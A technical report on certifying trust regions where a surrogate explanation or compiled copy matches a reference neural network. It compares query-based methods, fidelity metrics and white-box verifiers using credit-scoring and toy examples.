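# Certifying where a neural network agrees with a reference model, using only queries

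## The problem of knowing how far an approximation can be trusted

An approximation of a predictive model is a function that stands in for it, such as a short formula that explains one of the model's outputs or a compiled copy that runs faster. Approximations tend to match the original closely at some inputs and badly at others, and a good match at one input does not show how far the match extends. A *trust region* is a region around a chosen input in which the match stays above a level the user has set, under a stated guarantee. Query-based methods look for trust regions by running both models on selected inputs and comparing the outputs. They do not need access to the internals of either model, so they work on almost any model, but this also limits what they can prove.

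Home equity credit lines are a useful example. The credit-scoring company FICO has released data on customers who applied for them. According to Hugging Face's *HELOC* page, these customers requested between $5,000 and $150,000, and the task is to predict from a credit report whether a customer will repay within two years. Each applicant is described by 23 numbers, including an external risk estimate and a count of satisfactory accounts. Suppose a lender's model turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the lender rejects an applicant because her score is too low.

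In the United States, the lender must now tell her the principal reasons for its decision, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A complicated model does not supply these reasons itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to use explanation methods to generate the notices that state them, and examines one proposal from a US bank. In the simplest version, an analyst fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour on inputs close to this applicant's, which assigns points to the risk estimate and to the satisfactory accounts.

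The formula fits her well. The next applicant has a slightly shorter credit history and one additional recent inquiry. Does the formula hold for him too? For which applicants does it hold?

The formula does not show how far the approximation can be trusted, and people may not notice that this information is missing. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model trained on the same FICO data. When participants wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they often invented a plausible answer without realising it. For instance, some inferred a feature's importance from a chart that does not show importance. The sample was small and the missing information was different, but readers might also guess how far an explanation applies without realising they are guessing.

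### Black-box access and local surrogates

The analyst may have only *black-box access* to the lender's model, which means they can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, gradients or code. This is normal for anyone who buys scores from a vendor. The lender's model is the *reference model*, the standard of comparison, and the analyst's formula is the *approximating model*. The reference model may itself predict repayment poorly. Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that an approximation can faithfully reproduce the reference model's mistakes, so agreement with the model and accuracy about the world need separate checks.

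A *local surrogate* is a simple model fitted to approximate another model near one input. Two methods of building one recur throughout this subject. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates random variations of the chosen input, queries the original model on each, and gives more weight to variations closer to the input. It then fits a linear formula with few terms to the weighted answers and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

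*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which assigns each feature a contribution to the model's output for a chosen input. A feature's contribution is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could enter. The contributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's output at that input and its average output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

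Both methods produce a set of numbers for one applicant. To test them on a second applicant, the analyst needs a function that accepts other inputs. LIME's coefficients and intercept already define one. For SHAP, *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) first converts the contributions into an equivalent linear regression model.

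LIME gives samples less weight the farther they are from the input being explained, at a rate that depends on a width parameter. The user chooses this width before the fit. It controls which samples influence the formula, and is not a measure of how far from the input the explanation holds. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the definition of the neighbourhood as heuristic and the width as hard to tune, particularly when there are many features.

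An approximation can also have an acceptable average error over the sampled neighbourhood yet be least accurate near the input it is meant to explain. Burger trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional toy problem, picked 50 inputs at which the network was almost evenly split between its two classes, and fitted a surrogate around each. The mean squared disagreement was about twice as large close to the explained inputs as over the whole neighbourhoods. The inputs were specially chosen and the samples spread widely around them, so the factor of two may not hold for other surrogates.

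### The largest cube

The question becomes precise once there is a score for agreement and a shape for the region. Write g(x) for the output of the reference model at input x, and e(x) for the output of the approximating model that the analyst fitted at the input x0. *Fidelity*, f(x), is a score for how closely the two match at x, and higher is better. The version used here, one of several, is

f(x) = 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|.

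If the lender's model gives an applicant 0.62 and the formula gives 0.55, fidelity for that applicant is 0.93. The user also picks a *fidelity threshold*, θ, the lowest fidelity they will accept. An input where fidelity falls below θ is a *violation*. With θ = 0.75, the formula can differ from the model's score by up to 0.25 without a violation. That is lenient for a lender, because a difference of 0.25 could easily separate approval from refusal.

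The shape Dhurandhar and colleagues use is a cube centred on x0. Its *half-width*, w, is the distance from the centre to each face, so the cube contains every input whose features all differ from those of x0 by at most w. With two features, the cube is a square. With 23, it is impossible to picture, but anyone can check whether a new applicant falls inside by comparing the applicant's 23 numbers with those of x0 one at a time.

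However, a cube uses the same w for every feature, whether the feature is a count of months or a percentage, so it makes sense only when the features are on comparable scales. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) ask nearly the same question in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, but they use boxes with a separate lower and upper bound for each feature.

The problem that Dhurandhar and colleagues pose is then:

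find the largest w such that f(x) ≥ θ for every x in the cube of half-width w around x0.

A cube qualifies only if it contains no violations. Because cubes with the same centre sit inside one another, a violation in one cube also disqualifies every larger cube. The answer is therefore a single number, the size that separates the cubes with no violations from the larger ones that have at least one.

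The width w has no limit if the approximation is good everywhere, and no cube qualifies if x0 is itself a violation. A violation at x0 can occur with LIME, because its formula need not reproduce the model's output at the input it explains. SHAP's local accuracy property rules out such a violation.

Finding this number through queries is hard even when someone fixes w in advance and asks only whether that one cube is clean. The analyst can query only finitely many of the cube's infinitely many points. If the analyst knows nothing about g, each query gives information only about the point queried. The formula might match the lender's model on a thousand test applicants and still be badly wrong for an applicant whose features lie between theirs. Querying a fine grid is impractical, because even ten values for each of 23 features would require 10^23 queries.

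The size of the cube is also unknown. The analyst has no upper limit on w, and the right value could be a thousandth or a thousand, so a search has to find the order of magnitude before it can narrow down the value. Each cube it tries uses queries. The *query budget*, Q, is the number of queries allowed for testing one region, and it has to be modest if a lender wants trust regions for thousands of applicants.

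Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that, with an arbitrary model and a finite query budget, one can certify a region only approximately. They aim for a procedure that is right with high probability and approaches certainty as the budget grows. Others relax the requirement that every point in the region meet the condition. Havasi and colleagues, for example, require only that 99% of the region's volume be free of violations.

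### An example with a known answer

To judge any such procedure it helps to have a case where the true w is known. Dhurandhar and colleagues built one, simple enough to work out by hand. The reference model has d features and is made of three linear pieces. The middle piece covers the range from −2 to 2 in each feature, and only that piece matters here. On it,

g(x) = x1 + x2 + ... + xd.

The input to explain is the origin, where every feature is 0. The explanation has the right form but is a quarter too flat:

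e(x) = 0.75 (x1 + x2 + ... + xd).

Fidelity is 1 minus the absolute difference, as above, and θ = 0.75.

Let S stand for the sum x1 + ... + xd. The two functions differ by 0.25 S, so fidelity is 1 − 0.25 |S|. It falls below 0.75 exactly when |S| is greater than 1. The question about the cube is therefore how large |S| can get inside it. Each feature lies between −w and w, so the sum is largest when all d features equal w and smallest when all equal −w. That makes the largest |S| equal to dw, and the lowest fidelity in the cube

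1 − 0.25 dw.

This is at least 0.75 when dw ≤ 1, so the largest half-width is w = 1/d. Since 1/d is at most 1, the cube stays well inside the middle piece, so leaving out the other two pieces was safe.

With two features, w = 0.5 and the cube is a square with these corners:

| Corner | g | e | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
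| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation is worst at two opposite corners, where both features move in the same direction. At the other two corners, which are just as far from the centre, the features cancel and the explanation is perfect, so distance alone does not determine where an approximation fails.

If the square grows slightly, to w = 0.6, violations appear in two small triangles, one at each bad corner, where x1 + x2 is above 1 or below −1. Together the triangles have an area of 0.04, which is 1/36 of the square's area of 1.44. With more features, the bad corners become harder to find by chance, because a cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners and only two of them are the worst. For the lender's 23 features, that is two corners out of more than eight million.

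The example also shows how conservative a cube can be. With 100 features the half-width is 0.01, but a single feature could change by 1.0 before fidelity dropped below θ. The cube is small because it must cover the case where all 100 features change in the same direction at once. If real applicants never differ in that way, the explanation holds over a wider range in practice than w indicates.

An explanation can violate fidelity here and still give the right reasons. The reference and the explanation both weight all features equally, so the explanation ranks the features correctly on both sides of the boundary, even though it gets the size of the effect wrong. A lender who must name principal reasons cares mostly about the ranking, but fidelity in this form measures whether the size is right.

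### What a trust region is for

The most direct use of a trust region is to tell a lender which applicants an explanation covers. Dhurandhar and colleagues add that this knowledge could help with recourse, which means advising a rejected applicant on what to change. Such advice is of little use if the formula behind it stops holding halfway to the suggested change. LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation by default, so reusing one explanation for everyone inside its region could save a good deal of computation. Trust regions also offer a way to compare two explanation methods, by fitting both to the same applicant and seeing which explanation holds over the larger cube at the same θ. The explanation with the larger region is not necessarily better, because it may fit many applicants loosely while the other fits this applicant exactly but no one else.

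The approximating model can be a compiled copy of the network rather than an explanation of it. Deep learning compilers such as TensorRT rewrite a trained network to run faster, partly by merging and reordering its arithmetic. Because the order of operations affects how a computer rounds, a mathematically equivalent copy can return a different prediction for the same input. A developer who has tested the original carefully then needs to know whether the test results still hold for the copy. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this problem with black-box access to both versions, sampling inputs around a chosen one and running both versions on each sample. Each comparison requires running two large models, whereas a linear explanation takes almost no computation to evaluate. The comparison also shows only whether the two predicted labels match, which is coarser than a graded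 fidelity score.

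## How fidelity is measured, and against which reference

The size of a trust region depends on what counts as agreement. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### Comparing outputs

The score used so far, 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, compares two single numbers. A model that sorts inputs into several classes returns a list of probabilities, so the formula needs a distance between lists. *BELLATREX* (2022), a method for explaining random forests, uses

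f(x) = 1 − ‖g(x) − e(x)‖,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. If the reference model gives three classes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the approximating model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is √0.02, or about 0.14, and fidelity is about 0.86.

The threshold θ is easy to interpret only when outputs have a fixed scale. For a model that predicts house prices in dollars, an error of one dollar reduces fidelity to 0, so the user has to rescale the outputs first. Even when the outputs are probabilities, the score can drop below 0, because a linear formula can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1. In Burger's tests on census data, 18% of the outputs from LIME's formulas on new inputs fell outside that range.

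Havasi and colleagues define a yes/no version. The user picks a tolerance ε, and

f(x) = 1 if |g(x) − e(x)| < ε, and 0 otherwise.

For the applicant with scores of 0.62 and 0.55, the gap is 0.07, so the formula is faithful at ε = 0.1 and unfaithful at ε = 0.05. If ε = 1 − θ, the yes/no version and the graded one mark the same inputs as violations, except where the gap is exactly ε. But the yes/no version discards the size of the error, so at ε = 0.1, gaps of 0.11 and 0.9 both score 0.

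*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls two networks ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in the set. The two models are therefore ε-equivalent on any cube without violations, apart from the same borderline case.

### Comparing labels

Often only the decision matters. Write G(x) for the label the reference model chooses and E(x) for the label the approximating model chooses. Label agreement is

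f(x) = 1 if G(x) = E(x), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference assigns three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a compiled copy assigns them 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25. The reference picks the first class and the copy picks the second, so label agreement is 0, although the distance formula gives a fidelity of 0.94. Teuber and colleagues call two networks Top-1 equivalent on a set of inputs if their labels match at every input in the set.

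With label agreement, the user doesn't need to choose a tolerance, because every θ above 0 and up to 1 produces the same violations. Li and colleagues use this score for compiled models, but their θ is the largest probability of a violation that they will tolerate.

Two invented pairs of models show how much the choice matters. Each model has one feature, x, and approves an applicant when its output is at least 0.5.

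In pair A, the reference gives a probability of 0.9 when x is at least 0 and 0.1 otherwise, while the approximating model gives 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The labels always match, but the probabilities differ by 0.3, so fidelity is 0.7 everywhere. At θ = 0.75, every input is therefore a violation and there is no trust region, whereas under label agreement the trust region has no limit.

In pair B, x runs from −4 to 4. The reference gives 0.5 + 0.1x, and the approximating model gives 0.02 less. Fidelity is 0.98 everywhere, so the trust region covers the whole range. But the labels differ where the reference gives at least 0.50 and less than 0.52, from x = 0 up to x = 0.2. The region of label agreement around the input x0 = 1 therefore has a half-width of 0.8.

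| Rule for agreement | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs differ by at most 0.25 | Fails everywhere | Holds everywhere |
| Same label | Holds everywhere | Fails from x = 0 to 0.2 |
| Same label, or confidence gap under 10% | Holds everywhere | Holds everywhere |

Havasi and colleagues apply the last rule when they compare the sizes of their boxes with those of other methods. It is looser than their own formula, since it counts outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 as agreeing. That is reasonable if the lender uses the score only to approve or reject applications, but the difference is a serious error if the score also sets the interest rate.

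All of pair B's disagreements occur where the reference is almost undecided, so a user may not mind them. For such cases, Teuber and colleagues propose requiring the same label only where the reference is confident. With a minimum confidence of 0.6, pair B has no violations. But the guarantee then relies on the reference's confidence, and networks can be confident when they are wrong.

Average error also depends on whether surrogates are scored against the network's class decisions or its probabilities. Burger scored the same surrogates on the same inputs both ways. Close to the explained inputs, the mean squared error was 0.20 against class decisions and 0.11 against probabilities.

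### When the reference changes its own label

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls its two networks "reference" and "test", but swapping them doesn't change whether they are ε-equivalent or Top-1 equivalent. For compiled models, the distinction can matter. Some inputs sampled around x0 lie so close to a decision boundary that the reference itself switches label, and a developer may not want to blame the compiler for a disagreement there.

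Li and colleagues therefore also test for a "reference-stable" violation, in which the reference keeps its original label and the copy does not:

G(x) = G(x0) and E(x) ≠ G(x0).

Suppose the reference labels the original image "cat". Four cases can arise at a nearby image:

| Reference | Copy | Labels differ | Reference-stable violation | Copy left the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | no | no | no |
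| cat | dog | yes | yes | yes |
| dog | cat | yes | no | no |
| dog | dog | no | no | yes |

Every reference-stable violation is also a disagreement between labels, so these violations are never more common than disagreements, and a region is easier to certify against them. In one group of 50 inputs, Li and colleagues certified 12 against reference-stable violations and 1 against plain disagreement at the same tolerance.

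The violation probability is the share of all samples on which the reference keeps its label and the copy disagrees, so it can be low even for a bad copy if the reference rarely keeps its label. For example, if the reference kept "cat" on only 10% of the sampled images and the copy got half of those wrong, the violation probability would be 5%. This hardly mattered in the experiment with 50 inputs, because the reference kept its label on at least 99% of the samples.

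### Robustness as fidelity to a constant

The last column of the table compares the copy with a label fixed in advance, G(x0). This is a test of robustness, meaning whether a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that certifying robustness is a special case of their problem, in which the explanation is a constant. Setting e(x) = g(x0) gives

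f(x) = 1 − |g(x) − g(x0)|.

In the example with a known answer, g is the sum of d features and x0 is the origin, so the constant is 0. The constant's fidelity is 1 minus the absolute value of the sum, and its largest half-width at θ = 0.75 is 0.25/d. The linear explanation reached a half-width of 1/d. With two features, the half-widths are 0.125 for the constant and 0.5 for the linear explanation.

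A constant is a useful baseline because almost any approximation scores well where a model's output barely changes. An explanation whose trust region is no larger than the constant's has added little. Burger makes this kind of comparison with a score called Target-Model Skill, defined as 1 − D(e)/D(r), where D is the mean squared disagreement with the reference model, e is the explanation, and r is a simple stand-in such as a constant. A skill of 1 means an exact match and 0 means no improvement on the stand-in. With a constant as r, the surrogates in Burger's toy problem had an average skill of 0.74 over the whole neighbourhoods but only 0.26 close to the explained inputs.

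A model can have high fidelity and low robustness. An exact copy of a fragile network agrees with it on every input, even though a tiny change to an input may flip the label that both models give. A robustness test of a compiled copy therefore mostly measures how sensitive the original network was. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found almost identical robustness radii before and after compilation.

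### Comparing slopes

An explanation can also be scored on its weights. Let α be the list of weights in a linear explanation fitted at x0, and let β(x) be the reference model's slope at x, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. For models made of linear pieces, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest

f(x) = |β(x) · α| / (‖β(x)‖ ‖α‖).

They call this score a correlation. It is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If α = (3, 4) and β = (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96.

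This score does not depend on the size of the weights. The explanation that was a quarter too flat has weights of 0.75 where the reference has slopes of 1, and it scores a perfect 1 throughout the middle piece. Because the score takes an absolute value, an explanation with every sign reversed also scores 1 instead of −1. Such an explanation could lead an applicant to believe that a longer credit history hurts when it helps.

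The slope is also awkward to obtain from queries alone. The analyst has to change each feature slightly in turn, so scoring one applicant with 23 features takes 24 queries. If the model is built from decision trees, its output is flat between jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the formula divides zero by zero.

### One input or an average over many

Each of these scores belongs to a single input. Recent work on surrogates often uses "fidelity" for an average instead. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, reduce hundreds of local explanations to a handful, and define fidelity as the average loss over n data points:

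fidelity = (1/n) Σ ℓ(eᵢ(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)).

Here eᵢ is the explanation assigned to point xᵢ, and ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. Lower values are better, the opposite of this report's convention.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace LIME's single linear formula with a spline, which joins several linear pieces. To score each surrogate, they draw 50,000 inputs around the one being explained, compute the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate and the model, and average the results over a dataset. For a random forest on credit data, at one neighbourhood width, the average RMSE was 0.169 for LIME and 0.074 for the spline. The spline fits better on average, but neither score rules out a violation at an individual input.

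For example, suppose one approximation is off by 0.02 at 990 of 1,000 inputs and by 0.9 at the other ten. Its mean fidelity is 0.97 and its RMSE is 0.09, but its fidelity at those ten inputs is 0.10. Another approximation is off by 0.24 at every input, so its mean fidelity is 0.76, but it has no violations at θ = 0.75. Anyone who needs a region free of violations would have to pick the second approximation, despite its lower mean fidelity.

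An average error limits how common violations can be, but it doesn't show where they are. At θ = 0.75, every violation has a squared error above 0.0625. The first approximation has a mean squared error of about 0.0085, so violations can make up at most 0.0085/0.0625, or about 14%, of the inputs. The true share is 1%.

Measured fidelity also depends on where the samples fall. In Burger's toy problem, only 4.3% of the samples landed within 0.3 of the explained input, and 78% were at least 0.7 away, so the large errors near that input had little effect on the total.

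The average of a yes/no score is easier to use, because it equals the share of inputs that are not violations. Havasi and colleagues call this share the purity of a box. Seppäläinen and colleagues use a similar measure called coverage, which is the share of data points that at least one explanation in a set fits within a tolerance. On a census dataset, they found that a single linear formula for the whole dataset had a lower average loss on new data than full sets of local explanations, but covered only about 60% of the points. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they measured coverage on the training data and a large set of explanations has many chances to fit each point.

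### Faithful and wrong

Suppose the lender's model and the formula both give a reliable borrower a score of 0.30. Fidelity is 1, even though both scores are wrong. If the formula had given 0.80, it would have been closer to the truth but counted as a violation.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge on a dataset of medical insurance costs. The study trained a neural network, a linear model, and a second linear model that learned to imitate the network. The imitation matched the network with an R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.92, but matched the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. The network scored 0.87 on the costs, and the ordinary linear model scored 0.78. The imitation missed the part of the network's behaviour that made the network more accurate than a linear model.

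Fidelity can also stay the same while accuracy changes. Eshbaugh trained another network on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes. A linear imitation matched it about equally well in that group and in the top 10% of incomes, with an R² of roughly 0.65 in both. But the imitation's error was larger than the network's in the middle group (0.72 against 0.52) and smaller in the top group (0.84 against 0.93). These imitations covered whole datasets. A local surrogate, which covers only the surroundings of one input, has the same weakness because it is also judged only against the model it imitates.

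A compiled copy should reproduce the original model's mistakes, so correcting a wrong label still violates fidelity. Li and colleagues therefore treat a disagreement as a change in behaviour, which counts as an error only under a separate specification of what the model should do.

### A violation at the centre

A single query at x0 shows whether a search is worth starting. If x0 is a violation, the procedure of Dhurandhar and colleagues returns −1 instead of a width. This happened with LIME for one of their FICO applicants at θ = 0.75, and it would happen more often at stricter thresholds. On census data, Burger found that LIME's output differed from the model's by an average of 0.09 at the explained input, which is more than θ = 0.95 would allow.

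Compiled and compressed models can also disagree with the reference before any perturbation is applied. Li and colleagues start each search at radius zero and continue only if the copy passes there. When they simulated several networks in 8-bit arithmetic, 2 of 400 unperturbed inputs changed label.

A result of −1 means the approximation does not fit x0 well enough for the chosen θ. The user can fit a better approximation or accept a lower θ, although a lower θ also permits larger errors everywhere else in the region.

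The centre needs a separate check when a definition tolerates a small share of violations, as the 99% rule of Havasi and colleagues does. Their box must contain x0, the applicant the analyst fitted the explanation to, but a single point has no volume, so the box can satisfy the rule even when the explanation is wrong for that applicant.

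## Proof from the weights, and why queries are used instead

*White-box verification* uses a network's weights to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, so an analyst who has the weights does not have to sample the cube. A successful proof gives a *worst-case certificate*, a claim that the region contains no violations. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted this guarantee before they settled for an approximate one.

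A linear explanation needs little extra work. The analyst adds a path to the network that carries the inputs straight to the end, multiplies them by the explanation's weights and subtracts the result from the output. The enlarged network computes g(x) − e(x). At θ = 0.75, a cube is free of violations exactly when that output stays between −0.25 and 0.25 throughout the cube. Existing verification software bounds a network's output over a box of inputs, so it can handle the enlarged network too. It checks one w at a time, and the analyst tries larger or smaller cubes until the answer changes.

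### One neuron by hand

Suppose the reference model has a single neuron, g(x) = max(0, x). This function, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many networks alternate weighted sums with ReLUs. Let the explanation be e(x) = x, the centre x0 = 1 and the largest allowed error 0.25.

For positive x the two functions are equal. For negative x, g is 0 and e is x, so the error is −x, which exceeds 0.25 when x is below −0.25. The point x = −0.25 is 1.25 from the centre, so the true half-width is 1.25.

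The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the formula with a range. If x lies between 1 − w and 1 + w, and w is at most 1, then max(0, x) lies in the same range. Subtracting one range from the other gives anything from −2w to 2w. The verifier can therefore certify the interval only when 2w ≤ 0.25, which limits w to 0.125, a tenth of the true value. The result is too small because interval arithmetic allows g and e to take their values at opposite ends of the interval, although both depend on the same x.

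Cutting the interval into pieces fixes this. On a piece of length 0.25, the same arithmetic gives an error of at most 0.25, so ten pieces cover the range from −0.25 to 2.25 and certify w = 1.25. But with d features, the same cuts would produce 10^d boxes.

It takes less work to keep the formula in terms of x and split it into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the difference is x − x = 0. If x < 0, the difference is 0 − x, which is at most w − 1 inside the cube. The condition w − 1 ≤ 0.25 then gives w ≤ 1.25.

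A linear relaxation reaches the same answer without splitting. At w = 1.25, x runs from −0.25 to 2.25. Over that range the ReLU lies on or below the straight line joining its two endpoints, 0.9x + 0.225, and on or above the line x. Subtracting e(x) = x from both lines gives

0 ≤ g(x) − e(x) ≤ 0.225 − 0.1x.

The right-hand side is largest at x = −0.25, where it equals 0.25, so the cube passes.

The choice of lower line matters. The line y = 0 also lies on or below the ReLU, but subtracting x from it leaves −x, which falls to −2.25 at the right-hand end. The method then certifies nothing beyond w = 1, where the cube first reaches negative inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

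### How verifiers search

A real network has thousands of ReLUs, and relaxing each one can add slack to the final bound. Verifiers differ mainly in how they remove that slack.

Constraint solvers write the network as a set of equations, add the condition that there is a violation, and look for values that satisfy everything at once. The solver sets a neuron to on or off, works out the consequences, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. NeuralSAT, one of the competition's entrants, works this way and uses a technique from logic solvers to rule out combinations that have already failed. If every combination is ruled out, the cube contains no violation.

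Mixed-integer programming hands the same choices to an optimiser. For a neuron with input x between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua, y ≤ x − l(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and a = 0 forces y = 0. The optimiser then searches for the largest error in the cube. α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks.

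For larger networks, the leading tools combine bound propagation with branching. They carry linear bounds from layer to layer, as in the one-neuron example, and stop if the final bound is enough to answer the question. Otherwise they split the input box, or split one neuron into its on and off cases, and bound each half separately. Graphics processors can handle many halves at once. Ladner and colleagues report that tools of this kind performed best in both 2025 and 2026.

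If k neurons can be either on or off within the cube, all three approaches may have to check as many as 2^k cases. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time on the hardest instances. One competition benchmark illustrates why by encoding random logic formulas as networks with one hidden layer, so checking the property requires solving the formula. Four tools still solved all 100 of those instances, which had at most 100 variables. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, which means they may fail to prove something true, although any proof they return is valid.

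### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark is almost exactly the trust-region problem. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and a set of linear models approximates the network, each within its own region. The task is to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of a linear model's output throughout that model's region. The benchmark's designers added a skip connection and a linear layer to the network to form the extra path described above. The property held in 59 of the 60 instances and failed in one, and nine of the 13 tools settled all 60. A deliberately simple tool that propagates bounds without branching settled only 15.

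The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track, either by proof or by finding a counterexample. Its results on five benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Taxiing controller against linear models | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
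| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks for 100 image classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances change only one pixel. The transformers were harder, though they have only two or three layers. For traffic-sign networks with binary weights, no tool proved any instance, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45. Even networks trained to be easy to certify can be too hard for a verifier. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks, each limited to 1,000 seconds.

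Proofs about language models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the behaviour of attention in individual early layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), taking about one second per sample. Those bounds concern quantities inside a layer, so they do not show that the whole model agrees with a simpler one.

Bugs in a verifier's code can also make its answers wrong. In the main track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs there would probably have escaped a penalty. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

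Another gap is that many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step, so an input very close to the boundary can count as a violation on one machine and not on another. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

### Proving that two networks agree

When the approximating model is itself a network, such as a pruned copy with some of its connections removed, the analyst can subtract one network from the other and bound the difference. But separate bounds on each network allow their outputs to be at opposite ends of their ranges, even though both networks receive the same input. The one-neuron example had the same problem on a smaller scale.

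*Differential verification* bounds the difference directly, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron in the original multiplies its input p by w1, and the matching neuron in the copy multiplies its input q by w2. Then

w1·p − w2·q = w1(p − q) + (w1 − w2)q.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference between the weights. If both inputs are the same number between 0 and 10, and the weights are 2 and 1.98, the difference lies between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the separate ranges, 0 to 20 and 0 to 19.8, would only show that it lies between −19.8 and 20. Applying a ReLU to both numbers never increases the gap between them.

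Teuber and colleagues implemented this idea in a tool called VeryDiff. It represents sets of possible values as zonotopes, shapes that record how several quantities depend on the same underlying variables. VeryDiff tracks one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. If the bound on the difference is too loose, it halves the input box and tries again.

VeryDiff was tested on networks and their pruned copies. For handwritten digits, it proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, against 175 for the version of α,β-CROWN available in 2024. For collision avoidance, the counts were 150 and 121, and VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster on cases that both tools solved. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples to equivalence for the digit networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. The advantage of tracking differences may shrink when the two networks' weights are further apart.

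The method did not help prove that two networks always choose the same label, because even a small difference in the scores can reverse the order of two nearly tied classes. A bound on the difference guarantees the same label only if the original network's top class is far enough ahead.

Teuber and colleagues proposed requiring agreement only where the reference is confident. If the reference gives a class a probability of at least c, that class leads every other by at least ln(c/(1 − c)) in the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. At c = 0.9 the lead is at least about 2.2, so changing each score by 0.1 cannot overturn it. On classifiers for particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies the technique to robustness across the input space instead of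 around a single input.

### Why analysts still use queries

The most common obstacle to proof from the weights is getting access to them. A lender can give its own network to a verifier, but an outside auditor or a bank that buys scores from a vendor usually cannot. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out that white-box methods need the model's architecture and parameters, and often need adapting when developers introduce new kinds of layer. Queries work even when the model is available only through a web interface.

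Even owners have difficulty verifying compiled models from their weights. The competition's verifiers read networks in ONNX, a standard exchange format, but a compiler produces code for particular hardware and may expose no gradients. Li and colleagues only need to run the original and compiled models and compare their labels.

When a compiled copy differs from the original only in its rounding, a verifier that ignores rounding would find perfect agreement and miss the differences the developer is worried about. A useful proof would have to model the rounding in each operation, in the order the hardware performs them. That order can change from one run to another. Li and colleagues found that TensorRT's engines use different routines for different batch sizes. For one small network, 4 of 25,088 labels changed when they evaluated inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256.

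The reference model could be a random forest, a set of hand-written rules or a pipeline that combines several models, rather than a neural network. Verifiers exist for some of these, but each type of model needs its own encoding. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that formal methods for certifying explanations mostly cover tree-based models and quantised networks, and are hard to scale. A query-based method can treat all of these models the same way.

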